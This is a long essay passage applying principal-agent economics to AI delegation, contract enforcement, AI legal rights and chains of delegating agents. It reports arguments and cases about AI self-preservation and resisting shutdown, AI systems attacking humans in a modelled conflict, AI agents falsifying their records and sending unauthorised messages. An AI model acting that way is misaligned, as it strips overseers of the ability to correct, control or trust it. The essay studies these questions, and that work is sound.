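Most economic research on imperfect reasoning assumes that the agent is the one who reasons imperfectly, typically a customer who misunderstands a contract written by a sophisticated company. Carlier and Davidson looked for models in which the principal was the less rational side and asked several specialists, but found only two such models. Takuro Yamashita, an economist they consulted, said that such models are possible but that the questions economists usually ask don't require them. A reader of their post noted that Carlier and Davidson hadn't explained how they searched, which matters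 when the finding is that few such models exist.

Hanson has said that some models pair a limited principal with a perfectly rational agent, and that these models don't produce huge additional rents. When another participant in the discussion asked for examples, Hanson linked to three papers. The participant replied that in each paper, either the agent was the limited one or both sides were equally limited.

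The online tutorial *AI Alignment as a Principal-Agent Problem* is a more recent attempt to tie agency problems to capability. In its model, as the agent grows more capable, monitoring becomes more expensive and less effective, and incentives become harder to provide because the agent has better options elsewhere. This is a toy model, but the sales example can show how much each change might matter.

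An inspection costing 6 was worthwhile when the client was worth 100. Suppose a salesperson who can win a client worth 200 is harder to check, so an inspection costs 24. Inspecting would leave the owner 140 − 24 = 116, while paying a bonus instead would leave her 120, so she stops inspecting. If the salesperson could gain 50 by working elsewhere, she would have to give him 30 more than his usual rent of 20, and would keep 90. If he could gain more than 140 elsewhere, she couldn't afford him.

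Each change takes something from the owner, but none of them leaves her worse off than if she had never hired him. She can see the price rising and walk away. A less able principal comes to serious harm in such a model only if her limitations stop her from recognising a bad deal or getting out of one. Unawareness does the former. (Stuart Armstrong has made the separate objection that these models also assume someone can enforce the contract.)

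Carlier and Davidson complain more broadly that agency models are brittle, meaning that small changes in the assumptions can change the results. They quote a warning in a standard textbook, *Contract Theory*, that economists have found very few general results about the best contract for an agent whose actions are hidden. The sales example is brittle because the rent of 10 disappears if the salesperson has 10 in the bank. So there is probably no single answer to how large rents will be for AI.

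Hanson dismissed this as a generic criticism. He wrote that critics have said thousands of times that economic theories rest on doubtful assumptions, and could say the same of any theory in any field. He also said he had claimed only that the burden of argument should fall on those who think AI is radically different from the cases economists have studied, not that the literature was strong evidence against high rents. One commenter replied that some theories deserve more trust than others, because physicists can send a probe to a distant planet, while getting practical results from economics is "largely guesswork".

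Hanson is right that pointing out a theory's assumptions is not enough to dismiss it. But the objection about awareness identifies a specific assumption, and dropping it turns the owner's gain of 480 into a loss of 9,520. Hanson can also fairly ask critics to explain why AI should differ from thousands of ordinary agency relationships. However, his argument gives no reason to put the chance of an overlooked disaster below any particular figure, and in the example a 2.4% chance was enough to change whom the owner should hire.

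### When values and competence are both uncertain

Unlike the mayor in the earlier bridge example, people who delegate to an AI system rarely know its bias. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when a principal should delegate if she is unsure both what the agent wants and how good its judgment is. They consider how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, and its reach, meaning the decisions and options available to it.

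Herrmann and colleagues first ask when a principal should be willing to delegate any decision she might face to an agent. If the agent shares her values, she must trust its expectations completely, meaning that whenever she learns it expects a quantity to be at least some amount, she must expect at least that amount too. If its values may differ from hers, then once she learned what it believed and wanted, it would have to prefer every option that she preferred. They prove this for an agent that is certain of its own beliefs and values, and for a sufficiently rich set of possible choices.

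The engineer fails this test. Given a choice between a plan to spend exactly what each bridge needs and a plan to spend $100,000 more, he would pick the second, but the mayor would want the first. She was right to let him set the budget for a bridge, but she shouldn't let him decide everything.

For a limited set of decisions, much less agreement is enough. Suppose someone may be offered a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. She thinks the chance of rain is 50%. Her adviser is far too cautious, so he says 60% when it is certain to rain and 40% when it is certain not to. At a price of 50 cents, he buys only when it will rain, and she gains 25 cents on average. At 90 cents, he never buys. She would want the ticket at that price if she heard him say 60%, but she wouldn't have bought it without his forecast, so leaving the decision to him never makes her worse off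 than deciding alone.

Herrmann and colleagues also give an example in which the agent's values determine whether delegation is worthwhile. Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. On her own, she would always open it and get 2 on average. Bob first looks into another box and learns one of the two amounts that hers doesn't contain. If he shared her values, delegating to him would get her 2.33 on average. However, he values opening a box at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal odds, and she doesn't know which.

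If Bob is too keen, he always opens the box, which gives the principal 2. If he is too reluctant, he opens it only when he knows that it can't contain −5, which gives her 1.83. The average is 1.92, and she could get 2 by always opening the box herself, so she should decide for herself. Bob's information raises her average payoff by 0.33, but his values lower it by 0.42.

Such a result can be reversed when the agent has access to more options than the principal. In another of their examples, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice has access to three boxes and Bob to those three plus two good ones. If each box is equally likely to come up, Alice averages 0.67 alone and 1.9 with Bob, so she should hire him even for a fee of 1.2.

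Their scoring method can favor hiring an agent at a loss, though. In a third example, a box contains −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars, and Alice would leave it shut on her own. They recommend that she pay $50 to hire a cautious Bob who can look into another box. But his decisions bring her only about $23 on average, so hiring him would lose her about $27. This happens because the score counts the fee as part of the loss that Bob avoids when he leaves a bad box shut, although Alice owes it either way.

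The same reasoning applies to a mayor who is unsure of her engineer's bias. Suppose there is a 90% chance that he wants to spend $50,000 too much on a bridge and a 10% chance that he wants to spend $1 million too much. His average bias is $145,000. If she knew his bias was exactly $145,000, her loss from full delegation would be 0.021, in the units used before. Because she is unsure, her expected loss is 0.102, which is worse than the 0.083 she would lose by deciding alone. Her loss depends on the square of the error, so the unlikely $1 million bias accounts for most of it.

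A spending ceiling helps a great deal here. If the engineer would certainly want only $50,000 too much, the best ceiling would be $950,000. The 10% risk of the larger bias lowers the best ceiling to about $760,000, and with it the mayor's expected loss falls to 0.021. She can set this ceiling without finding out which engineer she has, but she does need to know that overspending is the danger, since a limit on spending wouldn't stop an engineer from closing the bridge.

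Herrmann and colleagues note that reach can also hurt the principal if a capable agent has access to much worse options. The salesperson's promise is one such option. To include it in the calculation, the owner would have to assign some probability to actions she can't describe. The framework also assumes that both sides have consistent beliefs and preferences, which Herrmann and colleagues accept is often untrue of AI systems.

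They suggest that a principal who faces the same kind of decision many times could learn from experience by sometimes delegating, sometimes deciding for herself, and gradually favouring whichever worked better. In their preliminary simulations, this led to the best policy. They add that this approach becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. Alice can lose 5 a few times while she finds out what Bob is like, but the owner who loses 10,000 may no longer have a business in which to use what she has learned.

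## When contracts cannot be written, checked or enforced

Most of the models so far assume that a court will enforce whatever the principal and the agent agreed. With an advanced AI system, the contract might not cover what the system does, there might be no way to prove what it did, and the system might own nothing that a court could take. These are separate problems, and economists have good answers to only some of them.

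### Four ways a contract can fail

Suppose a museum hires a shipper to move a painting. Dockworkers go on strike, and the contract doesn't mention strikes because nobody thought to include them. Or the painting arrives scratched, and both sides know the shipper dropped it, but the museum can't prove it. Or the museum wins its case and then discovers the shipper has no money and has left the country, so the court can't punish him. In the worst case, the shipper can drive off with the painting whenever he likes and nobody can stop him. If the painting is worth more to him than the fee, he has nothing to gain from an agreement to deliver it.

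Incomplete-contract theory deals with the strike and the scratch by giving someone the right to decide. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's summary, the main result is that the parties' joint profit is highest when ownership goes to the party whose decisions outside the contract affect that profit more.

But this solution also relies on a court. The publisher who owns a printing press can order a second print run only because the law stops the printer from keeping the press. Both sides must also gain from dealing with each other, as the publisher and the printer did when they had 30 to share. So the theory is little help to a museum whose shipper can't be punished or doesn't need its fee.

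AI might make the strike less of a problem. *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?* (Rinehart, 2025) draws on work by economists Roberto Corrao, Joel Flynn and Karthik Sastry, who separate the cost of writing a contract from the cost of proving a breach. Suppose a contract distinguishes ten levels of performance. To add an eleventh, the parties must distinguish it from each of the others, so the work grows roughly with the square of the number of levels, while each new level adds less value than the last. Even a tiny cost of writing therefore leaves the best contract somewhat vague. The cost of proof doesn't have this effect, because the parties pay it only for what happens.

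If AI systems can draft clauses for almost nothing, contracts should become more precise. But Rinehart doubts that proof will become easier, because he expects that data logs, model weights and a system's own explanations won't satisfy courts. Many AI systems also behave somewhat randomly, which makes it hard to tell a deliberate breach from an accident.

### What it takes to deter a breach

A penalty deters a breach if

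probability of detection × penalty ≥ gain from the breach.

Suppose an agent can gain 100 by breaking a contract, and the principal detects one in five such breaches. The agent is then deterred only if it loses at least 500 when caught, including the 100 if it has to give that back. If a court can take only 250, the principal must detect at least 40% of breaches.

Several weak checks can together catch as many false claims as one stronger check. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026), a paper about AI assistants that work for the same person for months, considers independent checks that each catch some false claims. Three checks that each catch one in five will together catch about 49%, because a false claim gets past all three only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of the time. The necessary penalty then falls from 500 to about 205. Su notes that the calculation fails if the agent can influence which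 check it faces.

An agent that owns nothing can give back at most the 100, so it gains from a breach unless detection is certain. If it has already spent the money, it has nothing to lose and even certain detection won't deter it, whereas the salesperson's lack of savings only made him more expensive to motivate.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that advanced AI systems would be in this position under current law. A company owns its AI system and may delete or reprogram it at will. If the system's goals differ from the company's, it should expect to be deleted or reprogrammed however it behaves, so the threat of punishment adds no deterrent.

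The argument weakens if the system might survive. Suppose continuing to operate is worth 1,000 to a system, and its owner will shut it down if she detects a breach. If the system would otherwise certainly continue, a one-in-five chance of detection deters any breach worth less than 200. If it already expects a 90% chance of replacement, it has only 100 to lose, so the same chance of detection deters only breaches worth less than 20.

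### Armstrong's objection

In his dispute with Christiano, Hanson doubted that a child monarch would do worse with more capable advisers. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, replied with historical examples in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*. Richard III, the protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. In Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, the chief administrator deposed the ten-year-old king Athitayawong after 36 days.

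Armstrong argues that economists mostly study agents where strong institutions punish serious abuse. In politics, where institutions have often been weaker, agents have betrayed their principals completely when they could get away with it. Hanson's argument therefore depends on institutions or rivals being able to restrain powerful AI systems, and Armstrong doesn't think we can count on that.

A commenter objected that Armstrong had picked only rulers who lost their thrones. If advisers deposed adult emperors as often as children, that would suggest the gap in wisdom between ruler and adviser didn't matter much. Armstrong replied that he had mentioned child rulers mainly because Hanson had, and that he had used their overthrow as an example of an agency problem economists rarely discuss. The commenter agreed that it fitted poorly into the economic literature, but still thought the comparison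 with adult rulers was the evidence that mattered. Nobody in the discussion gave figures for that comparison. Armstrong's examples show that the economic models leave out an important kind of failure, but not that cleverer agents make it more likely.

Carlier and Davidson accept that most agency models assume enforceable contracts. They think this assumption would fail if AI became too powerful for human institutions to punish, for instance after a very rapid jump in capability. But they find the assumption plausible while AI systems are about as smart as people, or if other powerful AI systems do the enforcing. They also argue that if people couldn't enforce contracts with AI systems, they would promptly realise this and stop using those systems. They conclude that we should expect contracts to be enforceable wherever people use AI.

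One commenter found this reply plausible but debatable and thought it assumed part of what was in dispute, though he allowed that trial and error gave some reason for optimism. But people may not notice an error promptly. OpenAI's alert came 68 days after its agents' first unauthorised message. People may also be unable to stop delegating, like the tax office that had let its assessors go. And they can learn little by trial and error about an agent that keeps its agreements only while someone can punish it, since its first serious breach would come after they had lost the power to respond.

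### Motives as a contract

Another commenter thought the debate had taken the word "contract" too literally. People delegate to software by writing it, and he expected them to delegate to AI systems by setting the systems' goals. Those goals would then be the contract, and no court would need to enforce it, because a system has a reason to keep its current goal, which it would be less likely to achieve if the goal changed.

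Economists sometimes recommend "selling the firm to the agent" so that the agent bears the full consequences of its choices, as the salesperson did when he paid 10 up front. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield write that the equivalent for a robot is to give it the true human utility function, a complete and correct account of what people value. In their sense, granting a robot "property rights" is just a way of choosing its reward.

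This avoids the problem of punishment but makes description and verification harder. The boat-racing program did exactly what its reward specified, but the reward was wrong. A system that protects its motives will also protect mistaken ones, so its designers may be unable to revise the contract. They also can't check what they have agreed to by reading a language model's motives from its weights.

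One of the post's two authors replied that both meanings matter. In an agency model, the AI system's motives are part of the agent's preferences, while enforceability is a separate assumption about its environment. A system with perfect motives needs no enforcement, but if there is any doubt about its motives, it matters whether someone could stop the system.

### Agreements that enforce themselves

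Two parties can sometimes keep an agreement without a court because each would lose future cooperation by breaking it. This is why the manager let her buyer choose a bad supplier.

Suppose each side gets 5 in every round in which both cooperate. A side that breaks the agreement gets 9 in that round, but cooperation then ends for good and that side gets 1 in every later round. Whether a side keeps the agreement depends on its patience, measured by a discount factor, *d*, between 0 and 1. A payoff in the next round counts *d* times as much as the same payoff now. The factor also reflects the chance that there will be no next round.

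Cooperating forever is worth 5/(1 − *d*), and a breach is worth 9 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Both are worth 10 when *d* is 0.5, and cooperation is worth more when *d* is higher.

If a side would get 4 after the breakdown instead of 1, it has less to lose, and its discount factor must be at least 0.8. If it would get 5, a breach costs it nothing later, so no amount of patience will sustain the agreement. The agreement is also more fragile if the other side often fails to notice a breach:

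| Payoff per round after breakdown | Patience needed if the other side notices every breach | Patience needed if it notices one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 5 | No agreement holds | No agreement holds |

Carlier and Davidson expect such agreements to fail when people would most need them. If AI systems were so powerful that the police and military couldn't constrain them, the systems would probably gain little from continued cooperation with people. They could copy themselves to do the work, force people to do it, or cooperate with one another. Their payoff after a breakdown would then be close to or above 5.

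The same test applies to the human side. A company that can replace an AI system with a newer one next month loses little if cooperation ends, so the system would have no reason to trust the company's promise to keep it running, even if the system was very patient.

AI systems might be able to bind themselves to one another without needing patience. Hadfield and Koh discuss programs that can read each other's source code before they act. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that such programs can cooperate even if they meet only once. For example, each could cooperate only if the other's code was identical to its own. If one program's code were changed so that it cheated, the codes would no longer match and the other program wouldn't cooperate. But people have no source code to show, and reading the weights of a large language model doesn't reveal what it will do.

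### Continued identity as an incentive

An AI assistant that forgets everything after each task has no future to lose, so Su proposes letting it keep the same identity, account and memory, along with a record of how long and how well it had served. A good record would earn it larger computing budgets and more authority. It would start with permission to read files and could later gain permission to send emails and run code. It would need approval for each action that spent money, deleted files or signed anything. The principal could reset its identity at any time, which would take away everything it had earned.

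Su models this as a repeated principal-agent problem. In the sales example, a bonus of 20 is too small to make the salesperson work if he is hired only once, because he nets 6 by working and 8 by coasting. Suppose the owner promises to keep hiring him until he fails to win a client, and never again after that. According to Su's formula, he will work if his discount factor is at least 0.25.

But the formula assumes that one lapse is certain to end the relationship. The owner sees only whether the client signs. If the salesperson coasts, he still has a 40% chance of succeeding and keeping his job, and if he works, he has a 20% chance of failing and losing it. With both chances included, the threat of dismissal still works, but only if his discount factor is at least 0.5, twice what the formula gives.

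Su also tested the idea in a simulation of an assistant with 3,000 tasks. The full system of budgets, checks and promotions had a success rate of 81%, compared with 54% for a fixed set-up. Almost none of this gain came from continued identity. Removing it reduced the value produced per unit of cost by 0.1%, while removing the part that chose a suitable model and budget for each task reduced it by 79%. Su explains that the other incentives in the simulation were already strong enough without the prospect of a future. The simulated assistant valued its future only because Su had programmed it to, so the test couldn't show whether a real one would.

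Su then gave 60 tasks to real language models. Telling the models that their bonus and continued employment depended on success made no detectable difference to their success rate, which was 90% without the message and 87% with it. Sending the more valuable tasks to a stronger model, and checking and retrying failures, raised the rate to 100% at almost five times the cost. The message was only text, though, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a model would respond if its identity really were at stake.

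Su warns that an agent that values its continued operation has a reason to resist shutdown, and that a capable one may learn to protect itself. He would limit this risk by keeping a new agent's authority low and making resets easy. But when an agent has more to lose from a reset, the threat deters it more strongly and it also has more reason to prevent the reset.

Longer memories don't always help either. Hadfield and Koh discuss records of past behaviour, which let future trading partners avoid an agent that has cheated, but an AI system might be able to erase or falsify its record. They cite a model by the economist Harry Pei in which participants can manipulate their records. In that model, cooperation always breaks down if participants stay in the market for a long time, but can sometimes survive if they stay for a medium length of time.

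### The case for giving AI systems rights

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, want to bring AI systems under contract law so that they have something to gain from peace. They consider systems that have somewhat different goals from people, can plan strategically, and are powerful enough that a conflict could go either way. They treat all humans as one player and all AI systems as another. Each can attack the other or ignore it:

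| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Salib and Goldstein count shutting a system down, or retraining it to change its goals, as a human attack. They think companies will want to do this routinely, because a system whose goals overlap 80% with its owner's is worth much more than one whose goals overlap 40%. The company benefits from replacing a system, while other people share the risk that it fights back.

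This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000, although both would get 3,000 if neither attacked. Salib and Goldstein write that only the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers. But that order is an assumption, and they acknowledge that one could instead model the conflict as a game in which each side prefers peace as long as it expects peace from the other.

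They first consider giving AI systems basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted. Owners could still make a system work for them almost all the time. Suppose the payoffs from this arrangement are 1,500 for an obedient system and 3,500 for humans. A system that expects this treatment will obey, because attacking would bring it only 1,000. But if humans left it alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by staying peaceful, so humans would be safe only as long as they exploited it.

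This peace is also fragile. If stricter owners reduced the system's payoff from 1,500 to 900, it would do better to fight. *Beyond Control*, a summary of the argument on an online forum, adds that trust is a problem, because humans could drop a promise to protect AI systems as soon as it became burdensome.

Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend giving AI systems the rights that companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. They have in mind many small exchanges between people and AI systems rather than a peace treaty, because if one side broke a treaty by destroying the other, nobody would be left to sue. For example, people might give a system computing power to use for its own goals in return for a cure for a cancer. Each exchange leaves both sides a little better off, and an attack would put an end to further exchanges.

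Suppose trade brings each side an extra 100 a year for as long as peace lasts. If the other side is peaceful, attacking gains 5,000 − 3,000 = 2,000, so the future trade must be worth at least that much to deter an attack. With a discount factor of 0.96, it is worth 100/0.04 = 2,500, and peace is better. If the discount factor is 0.9, the trade is worth only 1,000, and attacking is still better.

Even with enough trade, peace isn't guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by waiting. Each side must therefore believe that the other prefers peace. Salib and Goldstein suggest that law can help here even if nobody can force the two sides to obey it, because it gives millions of people a shared expectation about what others will do.

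### Who pays when an AI system breaks a contract

Trade also requires somebody to pay when an AI system breaks a contract. Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to arrange this. One is to register each AI agent to a person or company that is responsible for everything it does. The owner has assets and would lose 500 if penalized, so she has a reason to control the agent or stop using it.

But courts rarely hold people responsible for harm they couldn't foresee or avoid. They also usually limit a principal's liability to what her agent had actual or apparent authority to do. If she told the agent to make $1 million, the limits of its authority are hard to determine. Hadfield and Koh expect legislators will have to write new liability rules. Even strict rules would deter only owners who could still control their agents.

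The alternative is to treat the AI system as a legal person, like a corporation, that could sue and be sued in its own name. It would need assets under its own control that a court could seize, since a judgment against it would otherwise be worthless. Salib and Goldstein also argue that property would make legal duties effective, because a system with something to lose has a reason to avoid fines.

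Either arrangement requires a way to tell one AI agent from another. Hadfield and Koh point out that legal identity is an old invention, and that the Qin in ancient China imposed surnames to collect taxes and conscript soldiers. AI agents have no equivalent yet, and a court can't seize an agent's assets if it can't identify the agent.

Copying makes identification harder. Suppose a system gains 100 from a breach and owns another 400, and a court can take all of it. Detecting one breach in five is then just enough to deter the system. If it can instead commit the breach through a copy that owns only 50, the court can take at most 150, and the principal must detect two breaches in three. Salib and Goldstein treat copies that share goals and can coordinate as a single actor. A court would have to do the same, after first establishing that the copies were working together.

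### What an AI system would want from a contract

Rewards and penalties influence an AI system only while it wants what it stands to gain or lose. Hadfield and Koh note that a system's preferences might change during a relationship, either because people retrain it or because it alters them itself to gain an advantage. If a system agreed to work in return for computing power and later stopped wanting it, offering or withholding computing power would no longer give the system a reason to keep the agreement.

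An AI system's wealth might also grow. In the earlier savings example, AI systems went from holding no savings to holding half of all savings in 20 years. A court can seize more from a richer system, so fines would become more effective for a while. But a rich system could also buy its own computers and security and depend less on everyone else. Its payoff after a breakdown might then rise from 1 to 4, and it would have to be much more patient to keep an agreement. Salib and Goldstein consider the worry that AI systems would use their rights to gain power, and argue that the rights would do more good than harm wherever they had any effect.

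Salib and Goldstein think that trade between humans and AI could remain worthwhile long after AI surpasses people at every task, because of comparative advantage. Even a party that is better at everything gains by handing over the work in which its lead is smallest. They accept, however, that sufficiently powerful systems might need nothing from humans and face no risk in attacking them.

Suppose an AI system can spend an hour either doing research worth 1,000 or checking ten forms. Each form it checks takes time it could have spent on research worth 100. A person who checks one form an hour and charges 20 per form is slower, but hiring her still saves the system 80 per form.

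The argument depends on the system's time being scarce. If it could run another copy of itself for 15 an hour, the copy would check each form for 1.50, and the person could not sell her work at 20. The argument also assumes that the system has to respect her property. If the land and electricity that support her were worth more to the system than her work, it would gain more by taking them than by hiring her. A court could prevent this only if it were still stronger than the system.

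*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes rights that go further. An AI system would own its weights and the computing power it needs to exist, and nobody could take them away. The paper argues that an AI system's main reason to seize power is that people can switch it off. It considers the objection that a system might accept the bargain while weak and abandon it later, and replies partly that AI systems would also need the law to protect them from one another. But courts could not seize this protected property as a penalty, so the law could do less to deter a system that held more of its wealth in this form.

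An absolute right to keep running would also rule out an off-switch. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) responds that human rights often conflict and that courts have long experience balancing them. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that people can take an AI system offline for a while without permanently harming it, so a right to exist need not conflict with safety. This works for a short pause while someone investigates, but an indefinite pause would stop a system from achieving its goals as surely as deleting it would. A court would therefore have to decide how long people could leave the system switched off, and the system would have to accept the decision.

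## AI systems that delegate on someone else's behalf

A customer who asks an AI assistant to plan a holiday may start a series of delegations. The assistant might give the flights to one program and the hotels to another, and pay a local guide to show her around. Microsoft's Magentic-One already works partly like this. A program called the Orchestrator directs other programs that browse the web, read files and write code. The Orchestrator assigns work as a principal does, but it does so on the user's behalf, much as a foreman directs the building of a house for its owner.

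### Five tests for a principal

The business owner who hired a salesperson was a principal in every sense. The task served her own goals, she set its terms, and she could reward or dismiss him. She also bore the profit or loss and could make a legally enforceable contract. Each of these can be used as a criterion for identifying the principal, and in larger organisations different people meet different criteria.

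Suppose the owner's company grows and she puts a sales manager in charge of hiring. The manager sets the salesperson's targets, pays his bonus and can dismiss him. But the owner receives the profit and funds the bonus, and the salesperson's contract is with the company.

Or suppose a grandmother leaves some shares to a ten-year-old and names a trustee. The trustee hires a broker, tells him when to sell, and can replace him. Unlike the manager, the trustee signs the contract in his own name, because he is the legal owner of the shares. Yet he may not sell them for his own benefit, and the child who will benefit instructs no one. In American law, the trust itself can't hire the broker, though people might say it did. Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that agency law doesn't count trusts as persons, because they can't directly hold rights or owe anything.

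The manager and the trustee are intermediate principals because they delegate to others while acting for someone else. The owner is an ultimate principal because she delegates for her own ends and answers to no one. These roles apply to a particular task, so if a friend asks the owner to sell his car, she is his agent for that sale.

Which test matters most depends on why somebody is asking. Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* argues that the law ensures that people who act through agents don't escape the consequences of their choices. For that purpose, the main question is who should bear the result. A worker who wants to know whose orders to follow will care more about who can dismiss him.

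### Spending someone else's money

An intermediate principal may choose the wrong contract because she doesn't bear its full cost. In the earlier example of the client worth 100, the owner could get the salesperson to make an effort by offering a bonus that costs her 20 on average, or by paying him 10 and spending 6 on an inspection. If she chose for herself, she would inspect, because that costs her only 16.

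Now suppose the manager chooses. She receives a tenth of the profit, and she would have to do the inspection herself, which she would pay 6 to avoid. If she inspects, the profit is 70 and her share is 7, which leaves her 1 after subtracting the 6. If she offers the bonus, the profit is 60 and her share is 6. So she offers the bonus, and the owner gets 54 instead of 63. The manager would inspect only if her share were at least 60%.

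Unlike a human manager, an AI system that directs others has no dislike of inspecting their work and no share of the profit, and it may be unable to predict how much of someone else's money it will spend. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) cites research from 2026 in which the same model used up to 30 times as many tokens on one attempt at a coding task as on another. Leading models also consistently underestimated how many tokens they would need when asked beforehand. This gives owners a reason to limit how much such a system can spend.

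### Models that direct other models

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* calls a supervising model the principal. The supervisor divides a task among other models and combines their answers, for instance by a vote. Like a human employer, it can lack information that those working for it have, because each model has read material that the supervisor hasn't and may report a conclusion without the reasoning behind it.

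The comparison is weaker on who benefits from the work. The business owner kept the profit from her salesperson's extra effort, but if a supervising model got better work from the models below it, the benefit would go to whoever had asked for the work. The supervising model also usually can't promise those models a bonus, pay them or retrain them, though it can reword its instructions, reject an answer or give the job to another model.

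The supervising model is therefore an intermediate principal at most, and it isn't always obvious whom it is acting for. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, names three kinds of principals for them: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on the models, and the users of those products. Suppose a customer asks a travel company's Claude-based assistant to find her a cheap hotel. She sets the goal, but the travel company sets many of the terms and can switch to another model, and Anthropic can retrain the model the company uses. If the hotel is awful, the customer bears most of the consequences.

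Anthropic also publishes *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document about how it wants Claude to behave. Anthropic says the document plays a crucial role in training, and lists several Claude models among its authors. But a system can help write its own terms without having the right to decide them, just as an employee can draft a job description that her employer must approve.

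If the travel assistant passes the hotel search to a second model, it shouldn't be able to give that model more authority than it has itself. A customer who has set a limit of $100 a night hasn't authorised anyone to book a room for $200. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes a general rule that a system passing on part of its task should pass on only the permissions that part requires. The second model might need to see hotel prices, for example, but not the customer's bank details.

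### AI systems that direct people

Tomašev and colleagues consider three cases: a person delegating to an AI system, one AI system delegating to another, and an AI system delegating to a person. The third already exists in ride-hailing and logistics, where software assigns tasks to workers, decides the order of the tasks and measures the workers' performance. Tomašev and colleagues cite a growing body of research that links such systems to stress, health risks and worse jobs.

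The software directs drivers on behalf of the company, which chose to use it and collects money from the passengers. If the company decided to value short waiting times over low fuel costs, the software would send drivers to different places. A driver may never speak to a human manager, so the software can still seem like his boss.

A person or company usually pays for an AI system's mistakes, even when the system has a lot of freedom. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes how Anthropic let Claude run a small shop. Claude turned down good offers, sold goods at a loss and fell for tricks about stocking tungsten cubes, and Anthropic bore the losses. In another case from the paper, a company's software quoted customers the wrong prices, and its chief executive honoured them.

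| | Whose ends the task serves | Sets the terms | Can reward or dismiss | Bears the result | Can be a principal in law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner hiring a salesperson | Her own | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager hiring him for the company | The owner's | Yes | Yes, with the owner's money | Only through her share | Yes, but here the company is |
| Trustee hiring a broker | The child's | Yes | Yes | Mostly the child does | Yes |
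| Model directing other models | Those of its users and the companies behind it | Within limits | Can replace them but rarely pay them | No | No |
| Ride-hailing software directing drivers | The company's | Within limits | Only as the company allows | No | No |

Tomašev and colleagues imagine online markets in which AI systems advertise tasks and people bid to do them. They want the contracts to protect workers too, for example by compensating them if a task is cancelled, but a worker may not know who owes that compensation.

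Suppose an AI assistant hires a courier for $20 and cancels when he is already on his way. If a human assistant had hired him without saying who she worked for, he could have held her personally to the contract. Desai and Riedl explain that the law makes the agent liable because the other side had no chance to judge whether the hidden principal could pay. The rule also gives the agent a reason to name the principal. A program has no money and no such reason, so the courier has to find the person behind it. The marketplace could solve this by requiring every AI system to name a paying customer before it posts a task.

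### How bias adds up

In a long chain of delegation, every handover can add to the loss of the principal at the top. Suppose the mayor leaves her bridge's budget to the works department, which leaves it to the chief engineer, who leaves it to a consultant, who leaves it to a computer program. Only the program has the information to determine how much the bridge needs. Each of the four is biased toward spending $50,000 more than whoever delegated to it, so the program spends $200,000 too much. In the units used before, the bias at each step is 0.05 and the total is 0.2. The mayor's loss is 0.2² = 0.04, which is 16 times what she would lose if she delegated to the works department alone and it knew what the bridge needed.

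The loss is much smaller if the biases are independent. Suppose each tier is equally likely to want $50,000 more or $50,000 less than the tier above. With four tiers, there are 16 equally likely combinations. The biases cancel out completely in six of them and all point the same way in only two. The average loss is 4 × 0.05² = 0.01.

| Tiers below the mayor | Loss if all biases point the same way | Average loss if they are independent |
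|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.015 |

The mayor would lose 0.083 if she decided alone, so with six tiers that all lean the same way, she would do better to keep the decision. If the tiers' biases were independent, keeping it would be better only once there were 34 tiers.

AI systems in a chain may well have similar biases, since many come from the same few developers. Cheong and colleagues cite a study in which most of the 23 language models tested recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. Tomašev and colleagues warn that relying on too few kinds of system makes simultaneous failures more likely. If the correlation between any two of the four biases were 0.5, the mayor's average loss would be 0.025.

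But the loss from a shared preference doesn't always grow with the length of the chain. Suppose the four tiers are copies of one model, and each wants to spend $50,000 more than the mayor does. The copies agree with one another, so only the first handover adds bias, and the loss stays at 0.0025 however long the chain is. The loss does grow if each copy instead exaggerates its instructions. The first is asked for a safe bridge and tells the second to allow an extra $50,000 for safety, the second tells the third to allow $100,000, and so on.

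Tomašev and colleagues have a slightly different worry, that an error can pass down a chain of AI systems even if none of them makes it larger. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. If every system in the chain has a wide zone, a misunderstanding at the top can reach the bottom. They base this argument on studies of human organisations and don't measure the effect in AI systems.

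One proposed remedy is for systems to stop and ask when an instruction is permitted but ambiguous in context. A long chain of delegation could then be safer than a short one. If each of four tiers had an independent 30% chance of questioning a bad instruction, at least one would do so 76% of the time. If the tiers were copies of one model that all missed the same things, the chance would stay at 30%.

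A spending limit works in a chain as it did with a single engineer, provided nobody below the mayor can raise it. If four biases run in the same direction, a cap of $800,000 would reduce her loss from 0.04 to 0.029.

### Checking the bottom of the chain

The mayor may have no contract with the consultant and no right to inspect the program's work. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a supplier may also want to keep its own suppliers secret from its customers. They suggest that each tier monitor the one below and send a signed report to the one above. The principal would then check how well the first tier monitors the second, perhaps by requiring a certificate from an independent body.

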